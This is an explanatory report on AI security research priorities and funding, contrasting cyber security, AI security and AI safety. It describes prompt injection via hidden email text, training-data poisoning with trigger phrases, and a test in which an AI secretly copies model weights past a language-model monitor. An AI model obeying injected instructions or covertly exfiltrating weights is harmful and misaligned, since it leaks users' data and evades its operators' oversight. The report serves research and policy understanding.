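# Security in national AI research priorities, and how cyber security and AI security research differ

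## What do cyber security, AI security and AI safety research each study?

Cyber security researchers study how to protect computers, networks, software and data against deliberate attack. AI security researchers study how to protect artificial intelligence (AI) systems, their data and their surroundings against deliberate attack, including attacks carried out through an AI system or by the system itself. AI safety researchers study how to prevent harm from AI systems, whether or not anyone attacks them. National plans for AI research have long included security among their goals, but planners use the word to mean several different things, and a country can do a lot of research on one and very little on another.

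A problem becomes a security problem when there is an adversary. An engineer who designs a bridge has to allow for strong wind, but an attacker can study the drawings and look for the weakest bolt. This changes what counts as good enough. A program that mishandles one message in ten thousand may be reliable for people who send it ordinary messages, but an attacker who discovers that one message can send it repeatedly.

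### An office assistant and its attackers

A firm might connect an AI office assistant to its employees' accounts so that it can read incoming email, send replies and open files on the firm's shared drive. The assistant is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. Researchers call a system like this an AI agent because it uses tools to carry out tasks over many steps.

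Cyber security researchers sort the damage an attacker can do into breaches of confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people with permission can read the information. An attacker could breach it by getting an AI email assistant to send out the payroll file. Integrity means that nobody changes the information without permission, and an attacker could breach it by getting the assistant to alter the bank details on an invoice. Availability means that the information is there when users need it, and an attacker could breach it by sending the assistant so much mail that it stops responding.

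Whether the assistant is secure depends on the threat model, which is a description of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can do. In one threat model, the attacker is a stranger who wants the firm's contracts, knows one employee's email address and can only send email. In another, the attacker is a foreign intelligence service that has a stolen copy of the language model and can privately test thousands of messages on it before sending one that works. The same defence may well stop the stranger but not the intelligence service.

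The weakness that an attacker uses is called a vulnerability. *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Lohn and colleagues, 2023) uses the definition from a handbook by CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University: a set of conditions or behaviours that allows "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Software defects, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems can all cause a vulnerability. This breadth is useful for AI. An email that takes control of a firm's AI assistant violates a policy that everyone at the firm would recognise, even if the firm never wrote down that the assistant should ignore orders from strangers and every line of the code is correct.

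### How a model gets its behaviour

Ordinary software follows instructions written by a programmer. A mail server rejects a wrong password because someone wrote code to check it, and if the check is faulty, an engineer can find the code and fix it. A language model's behaviour instead comes from training. Developers start with a very large set of numbers, the model weights, at random values. Given a stretch of text, the model uses the weights to assign a probability to every possible next word (strictly, word fragment). The training procedure then calculates a loss, usually the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct word, so a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.3 and a probability of 0.5 gives a loss of 0.7. For each weight, the procedure works out whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, moves the weight slightly in the direction that lowers it, and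 goes on to the next stretch of text. After an enormous number of repetitions, the model writes fluent prose. Further training on example conversations and people's ratings of answers makes it mostly follow instructions.

A model's readiness to follow instructions therefore comes from all its weights together, not from a line of code that an engineer could edit. Musser and colleagues trace AI vulnerabilities to the interaction between the training data and the training algorithm, which makes the vulnerabilities hard to predict before training is over. This is one of four differences they list between flaws in AI and flaws in ordinary software.

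They also distinguish the AI model, which is only the learned numbers, from the AI system, which is the model plus everything around it. For the office assistant, the system includes the connection to the mail server, the permissions on the shared drive and the code that turns the model's output into a sent message. An engineer can often change those parts without changing the model.

### Whose problem is it?

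Some of the assistant's problems would exist even if it contained no AI. A thief who guesses an employee's password can read that employee's mail, and an intruder can enter through an old, unpatched flaw in the file server. Cyber security research studies such problems.

Other attacks go through the model. In prompt injection, for example, a stranger could send an employee an email with a line of white text on a white background, telling the firm's AI assistant to forward the latest contract to an outside address. The employee doesn't see the line, but the assistant reads it with the rest of the message and, if it treats the line as an instruction, sends the contract. The stranger broke no password, and the assistant used only the permissions that the firm had given it. In data poisoning, an attacker could act months earlier, planting documents in the training data so that a particular phrase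 later triggers a particular behaviour. *Our Research Agenda*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, treats both as ways for an outsider to take over the actions or goals of an otherwise harmless system, and lists the leaking of sensitive information by AI agents as a possible result. Adversarial machine learning, the field that studies attacks on learned models and defences against them, supplies much of the technical content of AI security.

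The same leak can happen without an attacker. Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the contract to Chris, and it picks the wrong Chris. A confidential contract has again gone to an outside address, as it did after the prompt injection, but this time it is a safety failure. Some remedies work for both cases, such as requiring a person to approve every attachment that leaves the firm, but the tests differ. A safety researcher can use a fair sample of ordinary requests to estimate how often the assistant picks the wrong recipient. A security researcher has to search for the worst message an attacker could write, which a fair sample of office mail is unlikely to contain.

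These fields are hardest to separate when the AI system itself behaves like an intruder. Researchers at the AI Security Institute built a test in which an AI system tries to secretly copy out a model's weights while completing a legitimate task, and a language model judges whether the theft is noticeable. Since no outsider is involved, a cyber security researcher would compare the system to a disloyal employee, while an AI safety researcher would see a system acting against its operators' wishes. Under the definitions above, the test belongs to both AI security and AI safety, and it may not be possible to assign it to only one.

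### Five uses of the word "security"

Policy documents on AI apply the word to at least five activities.

| Activity | Aim | Example with the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Securing AI systems (AI security) | Protect an AI system and whatever it can reach | Keep a stranger's email from steering the assistant |
| AI for cyber security | Use AI to defend ordinary computers | Let a model watch the firm's network for intruders |
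| Countering the misuse of AI | Keep people from using AI to harm others | Keep a fraudster from using the assistant to write fake invoices |
| AI as a national security risk | Find out what advanced models could do for a hostile state or group | Test whether the underlying model could help someone build a weapon |
| Research security | Protect research from espionage, theft and unwanted transfer | Keep a foreign state from copying a laboratory's unpublished work on the next model |

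The top two rows are the easiest to confuse. NIST (2026), the US government's standards institute, announced in August that it was joining the Genesis Mission, a White House-led programme that aims to double the productivity of American science within a decade. NIST said one of its two contributions will speed up the development of AI agents that detect and repair intrusions very quickly in power grids, water plants, hospitals and similar places. This is AI for cyber security. The agents will also need protection from attackers who could mislead them, but that would be a different project with different experts.

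Misuse research studies users with bad intentions. The UK institute's researchers built a benchmark, AgentHarm, to test whether AI agents refuse harmful tasks, and found leading models "surprisingly compliant" even when the user didn't try to bypass the safeguards. Tests for national security risk often leave the safeguards out. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had completed more than 40 evaluations, and that developers frequently supplied models with the safeguards reduced or removed. This is a reasonable way to learn what a model could do for a malicious user, but it doesn't show whether the safeguards on the public version would withstand an attack.

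Research security has the least to do with how AI works. In April 2025 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, led a report on threats from foreign states to British AI research. According to Cardiff University's *Urgent action needed to secure UK AI research* (2025), whose academics helped write the report, awareness of the risks varied across universities, and researchers had little incentive to follow the existing guidance and were discouraged from doing so by the pressure to publish. The report's 13 recommendations included regular government guidance on which foreign institutions are high-risk partners, and compulsory security training for new staff and postgraduate research students as a condition of grant funding. Following all of them would not ensure that a university's AI models resist malicious instructions in the emails they process.

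*A National Security Research Agenda for Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* was published in May 2020, before office assistants of this kind existed (CSET, 2020). In it, Buchanan, then director of the Cybersecurity and AI Project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), divided the field into four parts. Offence covers how machine learning might change the way attackers break into computers, and defence covers how it might help to detect intruders and remove their code. Adversarial learning covers the weaknesses of machine learning systems and of the data they depend on. The overarching questions concern strategy, including influence campaigns, accidents and stability between states. AI security in the present sense fits under adversarial learning, while offence and defence treat AI as a tool. The paper comes closest to AI safety where it mentions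 accidents, and it has no separate heading for research security.

### A change of name in Britain

Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, used "security" in two of these senses within a fortnight. His ministerial statement of 3 February 2025 on "the cyber security of AI", recorded in UK Parliament's *The Government response to the Call for Views* (2025), concerned the protection of AI systems. On 14 February, at the Munich Security Conference, he renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. According to the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyber-attacks and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. These are misuse and national security risks. Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", although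 it gained a team on criminal misuse and would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech.

The institute also kept its safety research. Ten days later, in a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee, Kyle (2025) accepted that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious users. The institute's research agenda, published that May, lists six risk areas: cyber misuse, dual-use science, criminal misuse, autonomous systems, societal resilience and human influence. Outside attacks on AI systems, such as prompt injection and data poisoning, appear instead under solutions, in the work on safeguards, which also covers the misuse of openly published models. The AI Security Institute therefore studies AI security in the narrow sense as one strand among many. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025) criticised the change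 as a turn towards defence uses of AI.

By late 2026 the institute's most prominent warning was about safety. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, its staff wrote in a letter that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows they will be adequate for much more capable systems. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited the letter to a parliamentary committee on 30 November.

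Other governments chose different names for similar bodies. The United States renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025. An associated group of companies and universities dropped "Safety" from its name a year later, according to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*. Australia has kept an AI Safety Institute, which signed a partnership with the British institute in May 2026. DSIT's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks* gives the name of the British institute's international network as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes neither "safety" nor "security".

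The terminology also changes in American documents from autumn 2026 onwards, because Executive Order 14434 directed federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) summarises guidance to the Marine Corps, which says the new term covers the same technologies as the legal definition of AI. Laws and historical records keep the old term.

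### How governments set research priorities

Governments set national research priorities in several places, most visibly in strategy documents that state their aims. American examples cited by the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, include the National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan of 2016, under President Obama, and Executive Order 13859, with which President Trump announced the American AI Initiative. Officials usually consult researchers when setting priorities. In June 2019, two subcommittees of the National Science and Technology Council, the White House-led body that coordinates American science policy, held a three-day workshop on research problems involving both AI and cyber security. NITRD's *Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity* (2020) summarises the discussions.

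Much research funding reaches scientists through calls for proposals, in which a funder describes a subject and scientists compete with their own projects. The US National Science Foundation works mainly this way, according to NSF's *Super Intelligence*, so what it funds depends partly on what scientists propose. The UK's AI Security Institute opened a Challenge Fund in March 2025 that invited work on preventing misuse and on keeping AI systems under human oversight, according to techUK's *The UK’s AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025).

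A government can also set up an institute and employ the researchers directly, which gives it closer control over what they study. Which department runs the institute also matters. Burnham dissolved Britain's science and technology department in 2026. Responsibility for AI strategy and the AI Security Institute went to the Cabinet Office, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes*, while research funding went to an enlarged business department, according to Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*. The ministers who write the country's AI strategy are now in a different department from those who fund most of its university research, so naming security as a priority in the strategy does not by itself redirect any of the business department's funding.

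## How much public AI research goes to security, and to which kind?

Security probably makes up well under 1 percent of academic research on AI, although the figure policy researchers cite comes from a count of something broader. In government budgets, the share can be almost nothing or more than half, depending on which activities count as security. For instance, the British Budget of October 2026 included £415 million for four projects under the heading "AI Security", but none of them has protecting AI systems from attackers as its main purpose.

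### Counting papers

Musser and colleagues wrote in 2023 that adversarial machine learning made up, "by some counts", less than 1 percent of academic AI research. Their endnote cites only one count, from *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022) by Toner and Acharya, who wanted to know how much AI safety research existed and which countries produced it. Both worked at CSET, the Georgetown centre that also published the 2023 report.

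They started from CSET's Map of Science, a database that groups papers into clusters by the citations between them, and looked for three kinds of safety research. Robustness research deals with AI systems that usually work but fail in certain circumstances, including under attack. Interpretability research is about understanding what happens inside a model. Reward learning research studies how a model can learn what people want from it instead of being given a fixed target. They chose search terms for each kind, such as "adversarial example", "transparency" and "human feedback".

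The search produced 42 clusters in which at least 5 percent of the papers used one of the terms and at least half were about AI. Toner and Acharya read 20 to 30 titles from each and kept 13 clusters. They then read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each of the 13 and dropped any cluster in which less than 40 percent of the sample looked relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers, about 0.8 percent of the more than 1.9 million papers in the nearly 2,000 clusters that were mostly about AI.

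So the figure that Musser and colleagues attached to adversarial machine learning is a figure for AI safety. They acknowledge in the same endnote that safety is broader than security. The difference is large, because only three of the eight clusters are about robustness, and they hold 6,154 papers, or 0.3 percent of the total. Toner and Acharya estimated that between 79 and 96 percent of the papers in these three clusters were relevant, which would leave about 5,600 and still round to 0.3 percent. The other five clusters cover subjects that researchers can study without considering an attacker, such as extracting decision rules from a neural network or teaching a robot by demonstration.

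Even the 0.3 percent includes some work that isn't about security. Robustness covers accidental failures, such as when a hospital's model makes errors on patients unlike those in its training data. One of the three clusters, with 781 papers, is mostly about testing and verifying that machine learning systems perform as they should.

The remaining research concentrates heavily on one kind of attack. The largest robustness cluster, with 4,406 papers, deals almost entirely with adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately altered to make a model get them wrong. In the 2014 paper that made them famous, researchers changed photographs of a school bus and a white dog too slightly for a person to notice, and an image classifier labelled both as ostriches. A cluster of only 967 papers covers data poisoning and backdoors (hidden triggers planted during training), along with more work on adversarial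 examples and some on AI for cyber security.

This concentration matters because an attacker may not be able to do what the researchers assume. Musser and colleagues complain that many of the studies let the attacker change individual pixels of the image the model receives. Someone who wants a car to misread a stop sign can put a sticker on the sign but cannot edit the picture inside the car's computer. A count of papers therefore overstates how much researchers know about the attacks an ordinary criminal would try.

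The 0.3 percent may also be too low. Musser and colleagues note that the count may have missed research on confidentiality, such as work on membership inference, in which an attacker queries a model to find out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. None of Toner and Acharya's search terms for robustness refers to privacy or model theft. Their totals also pool papers from many years, and one of the most cited papers in the reward learning clusters dates from 2000. The robustness clusters contained almost nothing before 2014 and began growing quickly around 2017, so robustness must have had a larger share of the papers written in 2020 than of the full set.

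Even if these omissions amounted to twice as many security papers as the three clusters contain, the true share would still be just under 1 percent. That allowance is generous, which suggests that Musser and colleagues were right about the size of the field even though their source had measured something else. But the estimate is rough. Toner and Acharya ask readers to treat their whole analysis as exploratory, and they give the share of relevant papers in one reward learning cluster as 81 percent in the main text but 56 percent in an appendix.

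*The state of global AI safety research*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), reports that researchers published about 30,000 articles related to AI safety between 2017 and 2022, which ETO still calls "a drop in the bucket" of AI research. This is about twice Toner and Acharya's total, in only six years. The difference does not show that security research grew, because the two teams used different definitions. According to ETO's *How we define AI safety tools*, CSET staff helped develop ETO's definition by labelling articles by hand as safety research or not, revising the definition several times during the process. The resulting clusters include data poisoning, but also algorithmic fairness and gender bias.

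Neither count separates security from safety. Both also end too early to be much help with language models. Toner and Acharya used the map as it stood before August 2021, and ETO's total ends with 2022, only weeks after ChatGPT came out that November. Most research on prompt injection, and nearly all research on AI agents that read email, came later. AI security may well have a larger share of AI research now, but AI research as a whole has also grown enormously, so more papers on attacks wouldn't necessarily mean a larger share.

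### What American plans fund

Security has been a goal of US national AI research plans since the first, the National AI Research and Development Strategic Plan of 2016. The fourth of its seven strategies was to ensure the safety and security of AI systems. The 2019 update added an eighth strategy, on partnerships with companies, and the 2023 update added a ninth, on international collaboration. Both kept the fourth, so security shared one strategy with safety in all three editions. This is weak evidence of how much funding security receives, because the plans set common goals for federal agencies but do not divide a budget among the strategies.

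Congress provided money separately, through the National AI Initiative Act of 2020 and the CHIPS and Science Act of 2022, among other measures. Musser and colleagues observed that much of the rhetoric around this funding emphasised "basic" AI research and the preparation of government datasets. They recommended that funders treat security as a necessary part of basic research and pay for work that companies have little reason to do.

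Free software for defending models is one such kind of work. A participant in the 2022 workshop said that an engineer can add a machine learning model to a product with two lines of code, while adding defences can take hundreds. Popular programming libraries offer hundreds of model designs but very few of the defences that researchers have studied. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had already sponsored similar work through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception. It produced a virtual test bed, a toolbox and benchmark data for finding weaknesses in models and trying out defences. The US government has therefore funded some AI security research in the narrow sense.

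The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave much more space to security than the 2016 plan did. It recommended a DARPA-led programme on interpretability, control and robustness against attack, and included a section on making AI systems secure by design. It also recommended evaluating the most advanced models for national security risks, strengthening the cyber security of critical infrastructure and investing in biosecurity. Counting all of these as security would make it one of the plan's main themes, but only the DARPA programme and the section on secure design are mostly about protecting AI systems. The plan gave no funding figures for either.

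The newest American measures mainly concern evaluation and defence. The Paris Peace Forum's *Unlocking Public-Interest Research on Cyber-Capable AI* (2026) describes an executive order of June 2026 under which the National Security Agency runs classified tests of what advanced models can do in cyber attacks. The following month the government launched a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle to coordinate the repair of vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure. The Forum, which brings governments and other organisations together on international problems, points out that neither measure funds research outside government. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation does not fund such research either. University researchers who want to combine AI and cyber security depend mainly on the National Science Foundation, whose budget for this work has come under pressure.

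Federal spending on cyber security research can't fill this gap in the accounts. The Forum reports that public agencies are the largest funders of cyber security research in every G7 country, spending far more than charitable foundations ever have, but that their programmes rarely cover problems that involve both AI and cyber security. A scientist studying attacks on AI agents might therefore qualify for neither AI nor cyber security funding, even though the US government spends heavily on both.

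### What Britain pays for

In November 2024 the British government announced the Laboratory for AI Security Research, with initial funding of £8.22 million. Its partners include the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Oxford, Queen's University Belfast and the National Cyber Security Centre. Of the British projects considered here, it is the closest by name to AI security research, but ministers also presented it as a way to build better cyber defence tools.

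UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), Britain's main public research funder, has committed £1.6 billion to AI for 2026 to 2030, its largest single area of investment, according to the government announcement *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. The laboratory's initial £8.22 million is about half of 1 percent of that. The comparison is a little unfair, because some of UKRI's money will presumably reach security projects, and the £8.22 million was only meant to get the laboratory started.

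The AI Security Institute has far more funding. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which then ran the institute, planned to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, or £240 million in all (DSIT, 2025). This was the smallest of the nine lines in the department's research plans, below the £558 million for the national measurement system. It was also slightly less per year than the £66 million for 2025/26, while UKRI's annual budget was due to rise by 13 percent over the same period. According to a footnote, the institute's money was for maintaining its current operations, so a year before the 2026 Budget the government wasn't planning for the institute to grow.

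Only part of this money goes to researchers outside the institute. The institute's Challenge Fund, which supports them, has £5 million and gives grants of up to £200,000, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. That is enough for 25 projects at the maximum grant. Even in this fund, proposals to study attacks against AI compete with proposals on misuse and other subjects.

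The plans changed on 24 October 2026, when the Treasury announced a package of AI spending for the Budget of 28 October. Two days earlier, governments and companies around the world had shut down websites after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites run on, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The Treasury had surely prepared most of the package by then, but the shutdowns help to explain why public discussion focused on cyber defence.

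HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) gives the sums for the first four projects in the following table. The sum for the fifth comes from the trade magazine Professional Security's report on the Budget.

| Project | New money | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|
| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | £165m | Biosecurity |
| AI Security Institute | £120m | Evaluation of dangerous capabilities, with some work on safety and on attacks against AI |
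| National Exposure and Real-Time Vulnerability Centre | £70m | AI for cyber security |
| National Cyber Shield | £60m | AI for cyber security |
| National Agentic Security Unit | £40m | Investigation of incidents in which AI agents go out of control |

The Treasury's four projects total £415 million, of which 40 percent goes to biosecurity, 31 percent to AI for cyber security and 29 percent to the AI Security Institute.

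The biosecurity money consists of £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for disease surveillance and medical countermeasures. None of this spending protects AI systems from attackers. OpenAI and Anthropic will also give the laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, twice its public funding, but these credits shouldn't count as public research money.

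The Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre both apply AI to cyber security. The Cyber Shield will use AI agents to defend British computer networks, and the vulnerability centre will use AI to search for weaknesses in infrastructure and across the economy. The Cyber Shield's budget includes a £25 million challenge fund for companies working on AI and cyber security, and some of that money might go to companies that protect AI agents from manipulation.

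The institute's £120 million is the hardest to classify. The Treasury says it is for testing new AI systems and developing technical standards. The institute also studies attacks on AI systems, but the Treasury doesn't break down the new money by activity. Work on protecting AI systems might therefore receive anything from very little to a substantial part of it. A quarter would be £30 million, more than three times the initial funding of the Laboratory for AI Security Research.

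Despite its small budget, the National Agentic Security Unit is relevant to AI security, because agents that go out of control are both a safety and a security problem. But its task is to investigate and respond to incidents, which is more like police work than research. Professional Security also reports £154 million for strengthening cyber defences. This may include the £130 million for the Cyber Shield and the vulnerability centre, so adding the two figures could count the same money twice.

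Published totals for the whole AI package also differ. ITPro's *Autumn Budget 2026* puts it at more than £600 million, while *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026) puts it at more than £700 million. The most detailed list, from the trade association techUK in *Budget Bytes*, supports the higher figure. Its items add up to slightly over £700 million: £415 million for AI security, £140 million for investment in British AI companies and government purchases of their research, £18 million to £20 million for a chip design academy, and £128 million for local and economic projects.

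The choice of numerator and denominator can move the security share by a factor of more than a thousand:

| Counted as security | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the poisoning and backdoor cluster (967) | AI papers (1.9 million) | 0.05% |
| Papers in the three robustness clusters (6,154) | AI papers (1.9 million) | 0.3% |
| AI Security Institute, four-year plan (£240m) | DSIT's research budget (£58.5bn) | 0.4% |
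| Papers in all eight AI safety clusters (15,197) | AI papers (1.9 million) | 0.8% |
| AI Security Institute, four-year plan (£240m) | The institute plus UKRI's AI funding (£1.84bn) | 13% |
| AI Security Institute, new money (£120m) | October 2026 AI package (£700m) | 17% |
| All four "AI Security" projects (£415m) | October 2026 AI package (£700m) | 59% |

The 0.4 percent is low mainly because DSIT's budget also paid for satellites, weather forecasting and all of British academic science. The 13 percent is a better measure of priorities within AI, but it is accurate only if all of the institute's work is security and none of the work UKRI funds is, and neither is entirely true. The share was similar in the 2025 Spending Review, in which the government set aside £2 billion for its AI action plan, including £240 million (12 percent) for the institute, according to Civil Service World's *Spending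 Review*.

Anyone interested in the protection of AI systems would probably learn more from how the institute divides its budget than from either the 59 percent or the 0.4 percent. A minister could quote the first figure to show a strong commitment, and a critic could quote the second to dispute it. The extra £120 million equals half of what the institute was due to receive over four years, but research on attacks against AI won't necessarily grow by half as well.

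### The European Union, Japan and Canada

The European Commission published an Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence in July 2026. According to the Paris Peace Forum, the Commission will use the EU's research and digital programmes to fund a first call on "SecureAI", about how well models withstand adversarial attacks. This is AI security in the narrow sense. The plan also includes a competition to repair software vulnerabilities with AI, which is AI for cyber security, and a secure platform for testing cyber security uses, which probably is too. The Commission also wants the EU to be able to evaluate models itself, since organisations outside the EU carry out most independent evaluations of advanced models.

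It is uncertain whether independent scientists will receive much of this money. The Forum found that the Commission had not yet decided whether the new projects would support independent research or mainly serve regulators and operators. The word "first" in the SecureAI call suggests that the EU had no dedicated call of this kind until ten years after the United States named the security of AI systems in a research plan. European scientists may have studied the subject before then under more general grants.

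Italy's AI law of 2025 set aside up to €1 billion for AI and cyber security, more than nearly every other figure here, but the money goes to companies as venture capital and none of it to open research. Germany is closer to funding research. It opened a first funding call on AI and IT security in 2024, though it framed it as applied technology. In June 2026 its National Security Council also approved an AI security institute, which so far has no money for outside researchers.

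Japan has chosen to evaluate AI systems without funding outside research. Its government adopted an AI strategy in December 2025, revised it in June 2026, and gave its AI Safety Institute the added tasks of evaluating advanced models and guarding critical infrastructure against attacks that use AI. The institute tests models by attacking them, and Japanese security companies have been able to join these exercises since January 2026, which gives them useful experience of AI security. But the institute commissions no outside research, so a Japanese university that wanted to develop a new defence would have to find funding elsewhere.

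Canada has one of the clearest examples of public funding for securing AI. Its research council and its signals intelligence agency, whose job includes breaking into computers, jointly fund projects on robust, secure and safe AI, each worth several million Canadian dollars over several years. The agency helps choose the projects, and scientists outside government carry them out and may publish their results. Canada's AI safety institute runs a separate programme of about 27 million Canadian dollars that covers AI safety more widely. These sums are small by American or British standards.

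### Does capability research get 400 times as much?

The Paris Peace Forum says that for every $400 the world invests in making AI more capable, philanthropy spends roughly $1 on AI safety and security research, and that almost none of that philanthropic money goes to research on AI and cyber security together.

The ratio of 400 to 1 is too low by the Forum's own figures. In a note, the Forum puts investment in AI capabilities at hundreds of billions of dollars a year and philanthropic funding for safety and security research at around $200 million. Four hundred times $200 million is only $80 billion. If capabilities investment is $200 billion, the lowest amount that "hundreds of billions" could reasonably mean, the ratio is 1,000 to 1, and at $500 billion it is 2,500 to 1.

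It is also an exaggeration, because the ratio compares investment of every kind with charitable donations alone. The British government alone planned to spend £60 million a year, or roughly $80 million, on the AI Security Institute. Adding that to the $200 million lowers the ratio from 1,000 to about 700. Other governments' institutes and grants would lower it further, and so would AI companies' spending on their own safety and security research, which could easily exceed all the donations. The Forum's figures are not enough to calculate the resulting ratio.

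A very large gap would no doubt remain after all these corrections. But the ratio can't show how high security ranks among a government's research priorities, because companies make most of the investment on the capabilities side, and much of it buys equipment for building and running commercial products. A country could have a ratio of 1,000 to 1 because its companies were building many data centres, even if its government divided public research money quite evenly. The British comparison between the AI Security Institute and UKRI's AI funding is more useful for judging government priorities, despite its faults.

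The Forum's survey of individual donors is better evidence than its ratio. Coefficient Giving, an American foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, had given about $330 million to reduce risks from AI by 2023. In 2025 it opened a call for technical safety research, with about $40 million expected, that was considerably larger than any single open call on AI safety from the US federal government. The Hewlett Foundation was a major donor to cyber security, giving $160 million between 2014 and 2023 before closing the programme as planned. Only small amounts went to work that combined the two subjects. The clearest example is the AI Safety Fund, which a group of AI companies and philanthropists set up in 2023 with a little over $10 million.

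Depending so heavily on a few donors is risky. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022, so did a research fund it financed. The fund had committed about $30 million to AI safety projects in nine months, and the researchers suddenly lost their support. National research councils usually provide money more slowly, but they are much less likely to go bankrupt.

In July 2026 the Hewlett Foundation returned to the subject with a pledge of $100 million over five years. This will add a lot to the money available for AI and cyber security combined, but it is mostly for the pledge's first priority, protecting critical infrastructure such as power stations and hospitals against attackers who use AI. It may not cover research on securing AI systems themselves, such as how to stop a stranger's email from taking over an AI office assistant.

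## Why has security stayed at the edge of national debates on AI research?

Governments knew about the problem by 2016, when the first American plan named security as a goal. Yet security remained a minor subject in research journals and budgets for years afterwards. There are at least seven possible explanations, and several could be true at once.

The evidence for these explanations is uneven. Public documents show what regulators worried about, which agencies paid for research and how many attacks people had recorded. Claims about researchers' incentives, firms' reluctance to look for flaws and the distance between AI and cyber security people rest mostly on the impressions of people in those fields. Many of these come from the July 2022 workshop that Musser and colleagues summarised. The participants knew the subject well, but people who attend a workshop on AI vulnerabilities probably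 already think the subject deserves more attention. The claim that firms spend too little on security rests mainly on economic reasoning.

### Researchers get credit for benchmark scores

AI researchers usually compare models by their scores on benchmarks, standard sets of test questions or images. If the best existing model classifies 90 percent of the images correctly and a new one classifies 91 percent, its designer can publish the result. Training the new model to resist manipulation by attackers might lower its score to 89 percent, because such training can make a model slightly worse on ordinary inputs. Musser and colleagues argue that academics, company researchers and government researchers all have incentives to fixate on small gains in these scores.

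Programming libraries have a similar bias towards performance. A library usually has to shrink a photograph before a model can classify it, and the fastest methods use only a few of the original pixels. For example, shrinking a picture from 1,000 pixels across to 100 keeps only one pixel in a hundred. An attacker who alters those pixels can make the model receive a different picture from the one a person sees. Safer methods exist, but most libraries default to the less secure ones. A model trained on images shrunk one way needs substantial retraining before it works well with another, so an engineer who never thought about the default may find it hard to switch later.

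Security research can have benchmarks too, which weakens this explanation. Researchers can measure the percentage of altered images that a model still classifies correctly, and most of the robustness papers that Toner and Acharya counted are about such images. The pursuit of scores may therefore explain which attacks researchers studied better than it explains why so few studied security. If the explanation is right, a respected benchmark for attacks on AI agents would attract many researchers even if nobody had attacked an agent recently. The explanation doesn't cover the choices of ministers, because they don't have to publish papers.

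### Attacks looked hypothetical

In September 2022, an official who doubted that anyone attacked AI systems could have cited Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), the public list in which cyber security experts record known flaws. Musser and colleagues knew of only one entry about a machine learning model. It concerned an email filter made by the company Proofpoint. Researchers had built a copy of the filter's scoring model and used it to work out how to write malicious emails that the real filter would let through.

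MITRE, an American non-profit organisation that maintains the CVE list, also runs ATLAS, a collection of attack methods and case studies specific to AI. ATLAS had 15 case studies at the time, and only one resembled both a real attack by outsiders and a type of attack that academics study. It involved Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations on Twitter. In 2016 a group of users sent Tay abusive messages until it became abusive too, and Microsoft shut it down within a day. Another collection, the AI Incident Database, labelled four incidents as deliberate, but only one was clearly an attack on an AI system.

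However, criminals had already made a lot of money by deceiving AI systems. DSIT's *Cyber security risks to artificial intelligence* (2024), a review by consultants and academics, lists more than 20 attacks. Researchers and companies' own testers carried out most of them, but two were large frauds. From 2018, two people in China used a hijacked camera feed to fool the facial recognition system at a Shanghai tax office and fraudulently obtained $77 million. In California, a man submitted at least 180 false unemployment claims between October 2020 and December 2021 and collected at least $3.4 million. He put photographs of himself in wigs on fake driving licences, then wore the same wigs in the selfies that the identity checking system compared with them.

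So in 2022 the attacks that were still hypothetical were mainly the technically elaborate ones. Officials may have overlooked the simpler attacks that had already happened because an attack by a man in a wig seems like a matter for the police, and few people would think to ask a machine learning laboratory for help.

The counts have risen a lot since then. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists 33 case studies in the September 2025 release. MITRE's *Secure AI v2 Release* (2026) reports that one MITRE project contributed more than 20 new ones. EC-Council, which trains and certifies security staff, puts the current total at 57 and calls them all "real-world" cases, although the collection has long included demonstrations by researchers.

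The number of flaws is harder to determine. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, used AI to sort about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. About 0.52 percent (roughly 670) concerned the kinds of attacks studied in adversarial machine learning. Another 1.05 percent (about 1,340) were ordinary flaws in the software and components used to build AI systems.

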